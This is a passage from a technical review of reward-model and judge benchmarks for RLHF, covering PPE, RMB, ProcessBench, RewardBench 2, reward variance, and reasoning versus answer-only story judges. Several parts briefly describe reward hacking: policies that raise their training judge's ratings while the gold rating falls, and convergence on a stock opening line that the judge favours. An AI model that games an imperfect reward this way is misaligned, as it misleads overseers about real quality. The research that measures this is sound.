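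Differences by subject are a more likely cause of the swap than a preference for length. OffsetBias has the highest AUC on Python programs, 0.710, while Nemotron is close to chance at 0.506, so Haiku's programs may account for much of the swap. The tables can't confirm this because they average over subjects for each generator and over generators for each subject. A preference for length might seem to explain the swap because longer answers from Haiku are more often wrong, but the human-preference results contradict this. On pairs where users chose the shorter answer, Nemotron agrees with them 62.7% of the time, more than any other reward model or judge in the benchmark, while OffsetBias agrees only 54.0% of the time.

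The PPE figures show no sign that reward models judge text from their own model family more accurately, as Hong and colleagues worried they might. The three reward models with Llama in their names (ArmoRM, OffsetBias and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) all do worse on Llama-3-8B's answers than on Gemma's, by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Skywork's Gemma-based reward model does slightly worse on Gemma's answers than on Llama's. However, there are only four reward models, and the prompts differ here too.

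ArmoRM is also the gold reward model in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Its AUC of 0.58 to 0.66 on these answers suggests that its labels predict correctness poorly when all the answers come from one model. It may still approximate general preferences reasonably well, since those depend on more than correctness.

### Why pooled benchmarks cannot isolate unseen generators

Most reward model benchmarks mix responses from many models and report one average. A large example is *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses responses from 14 language models to more than 3,000 real user prompts. GPT-4 scored each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers formed over 18,000 pairs from responses with different scores. They kept only pairs with a gap below 2.5 points, so the better response would not be too obvious, and gave priority to pairs from two different models.

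RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must score one winning response above at least two worse ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs right and 62.7% of the best-of-N lists. The lower figure doesn't show that the model is unusually bad at best-of-N, because judging each comparison independently with 78.1% accuracy would get lists with two losers right 0.781² = 61% of the time.

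Neither figure shows whether the errors fall on unseen generators. To find out, a researcher needs to know which model wrote each response and which models wrote the reward model's training data. Suppose the training data contains responses from 6 of the 14 generators. Of the 91 possible pairings of generators, the reward model has seen both generators in 15, one in 48, and neither in 28. If all pairings are equally common, an average accuracy of 78% could mean 78% in every group, or it could mean 90% with two familiar generators, 78% with one and 72% with none. A reward model with the second pattern would be a much worse choice for training a new policy, even though its benchmark score is the same.

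Even with complete records, pairs with one familiar and one unseen generator are hard to interpret. When the reward model picks the wrong response, it may have overrated the unseen generator's response or underrated the familiar one's. The unseen generators are also likely to be newer and better, so the two groups differ in quality as well as familiarity. Comparing two reward models with different training generators on the same pairs would help, because the difficulty of the pairs would then affect both.

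In a separate check of how well their benchmark predicts best-of-N results, Zhou and colleagues pooled responses from five models and had each reward model pick the best. They used small models of similar ability, including Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, because they had noticed that with large models a reward model tended to favour one particular model's responses, which made the scores unreliable. This can happen because those responses are better or because the reward model scores their style highly. Pairs written by a single model would not reveal this favouritism, but they would show whether the reward model can judge that model's responses at all.

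PPE has the same limitation. It publishes results by generator, but the reward models come from many developers with different and often mixed training data, so some may have been trained on Haiku's responses and others may not.

### Verifiers that check solutions step by step

In mathematics, researchers often train a reward model, also called a verifier, on solutions from one known generator, which makes the setting more controlled. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct tried to find an n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Its solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then wrongly claims that cos 208° equals cos(180° − 208°). A process reward model should score the earlier steps high and the step with the wrong claim low.

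*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early study from OpenAI, used one fixed generator at each model size to write all the solutions. It measured the reward models by best-of-N accuracy, the share of test problems for which the highest-scoring solution had the right final answer. Because the test and training solutions came from the same generator, the results allow a fair comparison of training methods but provide no evidence on new generators. The study also produced PRM800K, a public dataset of human-labelled solution steps, which other researchers later used to train verifiers for other generators.

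*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests process reward models on 3,400 solutions from 12 models of the Qwen and LLaMA series. The problems come from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts, out of at most five, agreed on the label. The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of a reward model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without. A reward model that accepts most solutions, scoring 80% on correct ones and 20% on faulty ones, gets an F1 of 32%, although its plain average is 50%.

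Most of the public process reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, and the resulting verifier did better than all the public ones. The solutions in PRM800K come from a single generator, which is not among the 12 in the test. A verifier trained on one generator's solutions can therefore transfer to other generators at least as well as the public verifiers do. The starting model can't fully explain its lead, since two of the weaker verifiers, from Skywork, also started from Qwen2.5-Math.

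The labels are the more likely reason. People labelled PRM800K, while several of the other verifiers were trained on automatic labels. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) supports this with results on ProcessBench. The PRM800K verifier did well with 264,000 training examples, and a verifier trained on the paper's own 40,000 automatic labels, collected with an uncertainty-based method, beat others trained on 200,000 to 500,000. The amount of data also matters, since a related Qwen verifier with 1.8 million examples had a higher F1 than the PRM800K one. None of these comparisons changes only the generator while keeping the labels and the amount of data fixed.

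Two of the verifiers tested on ProcessBench, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, both start from LLaMA-3.1 and roughly follow the same automatic labelling method. Their names suggest that one learned from solutions written by a Mistral model and the other from solutions written by a DeepSeek model. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek models wrote any ProcessBench solutions. A difference in accuracy between the two verifiers could therefore show which generator's solutions are better training data for judging unseen generators, but not how much accuracy each verifier loses when it moves from its own generator to unseen ones. Measuring that loss would require testing both verifiers on labelled solutions from Mistral and DeepSeek as well.

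Automatic labels can depend on the model that generates the solutions. Math-Shepherd, the method behind several of these verifiers, labels a step by estimating how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. If a step is correct but the rest of the problem is hard, a weak model may finish correctly in one of eight attempts and a strong model in six of eight, so the same step gets a label of 0.13 or 0.75. A verifier trained on the weak model's attempts could then score a stronger model's good steps too low, even if the difference in writing style doesn't affect it. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) also computes its step labels from an initial policy, and includes a test in which stronger models write the solutions. Such a test changes both the text of the solutions and the success rate that the labels are meant to estimate.

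Some models break a solution into many short steps and others write long paragraphs. ProcessBench removes this difference because Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide every solution again into steps of similar size, to make the experts' work consistent. A process reward model used directly on a new policy's solutions has to handle that policy's own way of dividing steps, so its accuracy could be lower than on ProcessBench.

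Zheng and colleagues also warn that best-of-N results depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions. For example, suppose a verifier choosing between two solutions ranks a correct one above a wrong one 70% of the time. If the generator is right half the time, the chosen solution is correct with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60%, a gain of 10 points. If the generator is right only 20% of the time, the same verifier accuracy gives a probability of 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 26%, a gain of 6 points.

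Final answers are also an imperfect gold label for reasoning. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. PPE's correctness labels would count such a solution on MATH as correct, so a reward model that scored it low because of the mistake would lose accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that no generator made these hidden errors notably more often than the others. Checking only final answers is therefore unlikely to favour one of their generators much over another, but it makes every reward model's accuracy on hard problems less certain.

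## RewardBench 2: a high benchmark score and a mismatched policy

Developers use benchmarks to choose reward models, so a benchmark should predict how well a reward model works in practice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *REWARDBENCH 2* for best-of-N sampling and policy training. Scores predicted best-of-N results well, but training with the highest-scoring reward models produced some of the worst policies.

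### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are messages that real users sent to a chatbot, and the responses come from people or from a pool of 20 models.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
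| Math | 183 | Its answer is incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that it should decline |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | It is incorrect, on questions with several correct answers |

In every domain except Ties, a reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random scoring would get 25% of prompts right. If a reward model's errors on the three comparisons were independent, a score of 76% would mean a pairwise accuracy of about 91%. In Ties, the reward model must score all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones, and it gets more credit if this gap is wider than the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. The best ordinary reward model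 that Malik and colleagues tested scored 76.7%.

Like RMB, the benchmark mixes generators and can't isolate unseen ones. To check whether mixing generators matters for factuality, Malik and colleagues compared prompts whose four responses came from one model with prompts whose responses came from several. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Recognising the better generator therefore gives little advantage in this domain.

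RewardBench 2 also found that reward models were better at spotting errors a model was told to make than errors it made naturally. More than half of the factuality set relies on instructed errors. A policy in training makes natural ones, so a reward model may catch fewer of its factual errors than the benchmark score suggests.

### Choosing among 16 answers from one model

For the best-of-N test, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model trained on example answers but not on preferences. The questions came from seven existing tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and chat. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers graded the answer it scored highest on each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average grade of those answers was 0.87,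 so the benchmark score accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in average grades.

This result depends on the choice of generator. Malik and colleagues also initially tried stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and a reward model's results on one test no longer predicted its results on another. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak generator, and developers improving a strong model can't assume it holds.

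### Training one policy with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. They graded each trained policy by its average on nine tests and reported its best checkpoint. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained from the same model with DPO on Tulu 3's preference pairs, scored 60.3.

Nine of the reward models started from the policy's checkpoint, or from a later model in the Tulu 3 series, and were trained on Tulu 3's preference pairs, sometimes with other pairs added. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Two reward models with the same listed settings produced policies whose scores differed by 0.8 points, so much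 of the 1.2-point range could be due to chance.

Three more reward models, trained on pairs with flipped labels, scored 6.1 to 41.4 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 38.0 to 56.4. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a reward model that is too poor to use, but scores above about 50 did not predict which of the nine would train a better policy.

The last five reward models either started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or trained only on Skywork's preference pairs. The table compares four of them with reward models that used the same learning rate and also made one pass through the data. Where two reward models share a recipe, the table gives both results.

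| Training pairs | Starting checkpoint | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 grade | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 and Skywork | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 and Skywork | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

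The three reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and the highest best-of-16 grades of all 17. Yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine Tulu-based ones improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. The original RewardBench and the correctness part of PPE also rank these three highest, so a developer who relied on either would also have chosen a reward model that improved the policy little.

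The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that have flipped labels. Those three also raise the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 grade from 0.65 to 0.91. The very poor reward models among the 113 may have raised the 0.87 correlation in the same way.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model from their policy's checkpoint with a good reward model's recipe, instead of using the finished reward model. The second and third rows from the bottom support the choice of checkpoint, since the same recipe led to a policy score of 60.4 when the reward model started from Tulu and about 55 when it started from Llama. The evidence that the recipe matters is weaker, because reward models with much lower benchmark scores trained policies just as good.

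### What "on-policy" means in this paper

Malik and colleagues call the nine Tulu-based reward models "on-policy" and the last five "off-policy". Here "on-policy" means that a reward model shares the policy's lineage and that its training prompts come from the same mixture as the policy's, not that it was trained on responses sampled from the current policy.

The mismatch in lineage is also smaller than the word "off-policy" suggests. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, respectively, from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because combining different tokenizers in PPO is complicated. This ruled out reward models from other families, such as Qwen, so the experiment does not show how much a less closely related reward model would reduce the policy's performance.

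The labels also don't show which reward models had trained on the starting policy's responses. Tulu 3's preference pairs include responses from this policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the three Llama-based reward models had trained on some of its output. The two that trained only on Skywork's pairs almost certainly had not, because Skywork released that dataset before Tulu 3 came out.

The Skywork-only reward model in the table beat the Tulu-only ones on RewardBench 2 by about 6 points, but its best-of-16 grade was about 4 points lower. It was already worse at ranking the starting policy's answers, which could explain why it trained a slightly worse policy. Adding Tulu 3's pairs to its training data raised both scores. The unseen generator is one possible cause of the weaker ranking, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how their pairs were labelled, so this comparison can't separate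 response shift from prompt shift.

The Llama-based reward models, by contrast, were the best at ranking the starting policy's answers, and their training data included its responses. Unfamiliar responses at the start of training therefore cannot explain why the policy trained so badly with these reward models. The best-of-16 test did use questions from existing tests, while PPO used Tulu 3's prompts. But the Llama-based reward models had trained on pairs from the same mixture, so these prompts should have been familiar too.

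### Drift during training

A reward model could rank the starting policy's responses well and then lose accuracy as the policy changes. Choosing the best of 16 responses shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of only 1.8 under Gao and colleagues' formula, whereas Hong and colleagues' policy reached about 7.5 early in PPO-style training. The best-of-16 test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy on the responses the policy writes later.

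Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this can happen even with unlimited training data. Training a reward model on the starting policy's responses finds the parameters that fit those responses best. Since no reward model can represent human preferences perfectly, it has to trade errors on some responses against errors on others. The best trade-off is usually different for a later policy, because that policy writes a different mix of responses.

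Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, but to give more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. With π₁ for the starting policy and πᵢ for the current one, the weight of a pair is

w = [πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)]

The weights can vary enormously. If the current policy makes every token in a pair of 200-token responses 5% more likely than the starting policy did, the weight is 1.05⁴⁰⁰, or about 300 million, and this pair would dominate the training. A standard way to limit this is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1 reduces the weight in this example to about 7.

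Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model after every block of policy updates by reweighting the existing data, with no new labels or samples. On summarisation and chat tasks, this gave better policies than standard PPO, DPO, and the retraining method of Lang and colleagues. This is good evidence that drift harms ordinary training, because the reweighting only corrects for drift.

But drift also affects reward models that match the policy, and all nine matched reward models trained good policies. Drift could explain the gap in Malik and colleagues' results only if it were faster or more harmful when the reward model comes from a sibling checkpoint. They do not report how far each policy moved. They do report each policy's best checkpoint, which should hide a late decline, so a gradual loss of accuracy is a less likely explanation. An early decline remains possible, because a policy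 could have improved and then declined before its first saved checkpoint. The saved checkpoints do not include the start, since the worst policy's best checkpoint scored 38.0, far below the starting score of 54.1.

Drift isn't always harmful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracked the gap between a reward and the true accuracy of a policy's answers, and the gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 training steps. The answers got longer during training but did not receive higher rewards.

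### Scores that are too close together

Reward scale could also explain how the same reward model can do well in best-of-N sampling and badly in PPO. In the first section's example, a reward model scored four responses 0.8, 1.5, −0.2 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.395. Dividing every score by 10 doesn't change pairwise accuracy or the best-of-4 choice, but it makes the variance 100 times smaller. PPO uses the score values, so the smaller differences would push the policy much less toward the higher-scoring responses.

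The KL penalty makes the scale of the scores matter more. The policy that maximises the penalised objective depends on the reward divided by β, so halving the spread of the scores has the same effect as doubling β. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05, then repeated the mismatched runs with β = 0.0325 and found that the gap remained. The lower β would compensate for scores with about two-thirds of the usual spread, but a larger difference in scale could still explain the gap.

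Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives one policy's responses to a prompt. Under idealised training with exact gradients and very small steps, the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the initial average reward variance. Dividing the initial variance by eight doubles this minimum time. This bound holds however accurate the reward model is.

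It also explains why a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. For a policy that writes the excellent answer 20% of the time, the reward variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0001, so almost every response gets the same score and training barely changes the policy. A reward model that favours a different excellent answer could have the opposite effect on the two policies. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

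Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models, each starting from the policy's own checkpoint. The share of training prompts with response pairs sampled from the starting policy ranged from 0% to 100% across the five models. The remaining prompts had UltraFeedback's pairs, relabelled by ArmoRM.

| Share of training prompts with pairs from the policy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
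|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's pairs | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Reward variance on the policy's responses | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

This experiment directly tests what Anthropic's and Lang and colleagues' experiments did not, although it covers only the policy before reinforcement learning. The reward model that never trained on the policy's responses is 17.5 points less accurate on the policy's pairs than on UltraFeedback's. Training on the policy's pairs recovers 7.3 of those points. The remaining 10 are probably due to the difficulty of ranking two responses from the same model. Replacing up to half of the UltraFeedback pairs with the policy's barely reduces accuracy on UltraFeedback.

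A shared checkpoint therefore does not guarantee good accuracy on the policy's responses. All five reward models had a shared checkpoint, but the one with no pairs from the policy got only 58.7%. The reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses also trained the policy badly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. It improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than ArmoRM itself did. But over a longer run, the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner, and the score could fall. Across these reward models, the gain in ArmoRM score after one epoch had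 a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few reward models, one of them built to have low variance.

Low variance is consistent with the results of the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues do not report how much each reward model's scores varied on the policy's responses. They could easily measure this on the samples they had already collected for the best-of-16 test.

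Variance also depends on the policy, regardless of the reward model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Neither of the two rewards compared gave the policy much to learn from in those groups, so the more accurate reward improved the policy less than its accuracy would suggest.

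### A preference for familiar text

A reward model's starting checkpoint also affects which text it scores highly. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked text from their own base model, or its relatives, slightly higher than the other reward models did. This held whichever data the reward models had trained on, although training on Tulu 3's pairs also raised the ranks of Tulu's responses.

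This does not contradict the PPE results, in which reward models were no more accurate on text from their own family. In PPE's correctness part and in policy training, one generator writes all the responses being compared, so a bonus that the reward model adds equally to each of them cancels out. The preference could still matter in training if some of the policy's responses resemble text from the reward model's own family more than others do. A Llama-based reward model might then push the Tulu policy towards Llama's style, whereas in best-of-16 sampling it could only choose among answers that Tulu already writes. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has shown that the preference caused them, and the measured preference is small.

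*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also finds that the starting checkpoint has a lasting effect. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour systematically different values, even after training on the same kind and amount of preference data, and the paper traces these differences to the pretrained models. But the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models in the PPO experiment share a pretrained model, so any difference between them must come from later fine-tuning.

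### Evidence from other policies

Razin and colleagues also tested reward models from different families, which Malik and colleagues could not do. They trained policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 series, each with four public reward models whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model for raising the gold score differed from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance on every policy's responses. Training with it increased its own reward the most, but the gold score did not rise to match.

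This confirms that no single ranking of reward models suits every policy, but it does not confirm the lineage effect, because Razin and colleagues attribute the differences to variance and accuracy. A mismatch also does not always prevent improvement. Hong and colleagues improved a Qwen policy with Llama-based reward models, though they had no Qwen-based reward model of similar quality to compare them with.

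In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks for measuring downstream quality with unrelated question sets and generic judge models, which they consider poor substitutes for open-ended tasks. In their own benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash writes both responses in each pair, one that follows a particular user's preferences and one that violates them. They report that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of earlier benchmarks for personal preferences. This may be partly because they grade the policies by the same user-specific criteria that define the benchmark's labels. Their criticism applies more to the size of Malik and colleagues' correlations than to the lineage effect, since Malik and colleagues graded the matched and mismatched policies on the same nine tests.

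*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for such reversals in generative reward models, tracing them to judges that pick the right response for the wrong reasons.

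## Judges that agree more with fixed labels but train worse policies

The reward models that did best on RewardBench 2 trained some of the worst policies, possibly because they started from a different checkpoint than the policy. Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal even though all their judges and policies came from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Their judges were generative reward models that either output just "A" or "B" (answer-only judges) or wrote an analysis first (reasoning judges). The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of labelled pairs, but the answer-only judges usually trained better policies.

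### From Reddit votes to a policy's own stories

The task was to write a short story from a prompt, and no answer key can settle which of two stories is better. Raychev and colleagues therefore built their labels in a chain:

1. Reddit users voted on stories that other users had written to the same prompt. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, turned these votes into pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar vote counts. In each remaining pair, the story with more votes was also the newer one, so it did not win just by being online longer.
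2. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to predict which story had more votes. This answer-only model is the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
3. The gold judge labelled about 21,800 other pairs of Reddit stories. The team used these labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.
4. The smaller judges then supplied the labels for online DPO, which trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on their own stories.

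Every ten training steps, the policy also wrote stories for 1,000 fixed prompts. The gold judge and the training judge each compared these stories with those from other stages of training and other runs, which gave every version of the policy two Elo ratings.

The smaller judges' accuracy is how often they agree with the gold judge, not with Reddit users' votes. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of pairs. If its disagreements with the gold judge were independent of the gold judge's disagreements with the votes, it would match the votes on 0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21 = 69% of pairs.

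### Why this is a change of generator

The judges learned only from stories written by people, but during policy training they judged stories written by a Qwen3 model, so every policy was an unseen generator. The prompts came from the same Reddit forum, so this is mostly response shift. The judges' training pairs also contained stories by two different people with clearly different vote counts, whereas one policy writes both stories in an online DPO pair.

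The same shift could also make the gold judge's ratings unreliable. Fein and colleagues provide some evidence on this from reward models they trained on the same kind of Reddit data. Their best model agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

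Fein and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the reward model generalises to stories from language models, but the evidence is weak because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. If the scores and the workers' own ratings are both normally distributed, 56.4% on these extreme pairs corresponds to only 51% or 52% on two randomly chosen stories. The result could be low partly because GPT's stories were all about equally good, or because one worker's choice is noisier than the votes of many Reddit users. They also tested their best reward model on five sets of mostly model-written text, and its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Those sets compare edited drafts, so the generator isn't the only difference from the training data.

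### Reasoning judges won on fixed pairs and lost in training

Raychev and colleagues trained the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning on the gold labels. They trained the reasoning judges with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for each input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An output earned a reward if its verdict matched the gold label.

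At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate than the answer-only judge on the fixed pairs, but this advantage depended on GRPO training. The original Qwen3-4B got 60.0% with reasoning, and fine-tuning it on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B raised this only to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% with GRPO. Fein and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on reasoning written by another model, and these were less accurate than their answer-only judges (72% against 78%).

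The team then trained a policy with each kind of judge for eight combinations of policy and judge size. The table shows the difference between the two policies' highest gold ratings. The last column gives the expected win rate of the policy trained with the answer-only judge, which is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) for a lead of d Elo points.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in Elo points (95% interval) | Expected win rate |
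|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The answer-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of these the interval for its lead excludes zero. The intervals come from resampling the gold judge's recorded comparisons. They do not include variation between training runs, and each judge trained only one policy per setting. Each policy's rating is also noisy because it is the highest among about 47 versions of that policy. Averaging each policy's five highest ratings gives the same seven-to-one result, with a smaller average lead (107 points instead of 126).

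After about step 320, the 4B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge kept improving by that judge's ratings but got worse by the gold judge's. In a separate set of ratings, which can't be compared with those in the table, its gold rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the Elo formula, the reasoning judge would prefer the later policy's stories to the earlier policy's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would prefer them only about 15% of the time. The gold rating of the policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge peaked at 961.

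Single ratings are unreliable, however. At step 450, a policy trained with the original Qwen3-4B as its reasoning judge was rated 414, below the 577 of the policy trained with the GRPO-trained judge. At step 460, it was rated 542, above the other policy's 501. The decline after the peak was more consistent. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with answer-only judges lost 60.

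### Longer judge training and larger policies

The two kinds of judge differ in several ways at once. A narrower experiment used one 4B reasoning judge, saved at seven points in its GRPO training. Its accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy with each saved version, and the 250-step judge produced a better policy than the 300-step one. Since both versions have the same size, format and training method, the result suggests that the last 3 points of accuracy did not improve the policy and may have made it worse. But they trained only one policy per version, and the published chart shows fitted curves instead of the individual ratings, so chance could also explain the difference.

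Larger judges usually trained better policies. With a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge gave the highest peak rating, 1,719, so a judge larger than the policy helped. Among reasoning judges, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one (1,507 against 1,451). Across all 16 policies, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. These estimates are rough because the regression fits six coefficients to 16 data points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a related pattern on fixed benchmarks. Reward models that output a score were better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

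Larger policies reached higher gold ratings with a 4B answer-only judge, but with a 4B reasoning judge they also peaked earlier. With the reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. In the table, the answer-only judge's lead grows with policy size, from −35 points for the smallest policy to 302 for the largest.

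Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect, but they used ordinary reward models. If the pattern for reasoning judges is real, a developer who tests a judge on a small policy to save money could miss a failure that appears only with the full-sized policy.

### How a more accurate judge can do more damage

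Raychev and colleagues use the DPO loss to explain why a judge's accuracy alone doesn't determine what a policy learns. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin for the gold-preferred story over the other one, minus the starting model's margin. If the judge labels the pair correctly, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), and a training step pushes Δ up with weight β(1 − σ(βΔ)). If the judge labels it incorrectly, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ), and the step pushes Δ down with weight βσ(βΔ). At the start Δ is zero and both weights are β/2, so one wrong label cancels one right label on a similar pair. Errors scattered over many kinds of pairs therefore mostly slow the policy's learning, but errors concentrated on one kind of pair push it steadily in the wrong direction.

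Suppose, for example, that a judge always prefers a story with a certain stock opening line, that the gold judge always prefers the story without it, and that the two agree on every other pair. If a share f of the policy's stories have the line, exactly one story has it in 2f(1 − f) of the pairs, and the judge gets those pairs wrong:

| Share of stories with the stock opening | Judge's accuracy on the policy's pairs |
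|---|---|
| 11% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 89% | 80% |

A second judge with 80% accuracy and scattered errors would be a much safer choice, although both judges are equally accurate at the start. The first judge's accuracy also returns to 80% by the end of training, when almost every story has the bad opening, because both stories in most pairs now contain the line. Even accuracy on the policy's own responses can therefore look fine if it is measured only before and after training.

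Policies do converge in this way. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best version of the answer-only policy had the same opening line. This policy repeated lines more often than the one trained with the reasoning judge, yet it had the higher gold rating. The gold judge evidently does not reward variety across stories.

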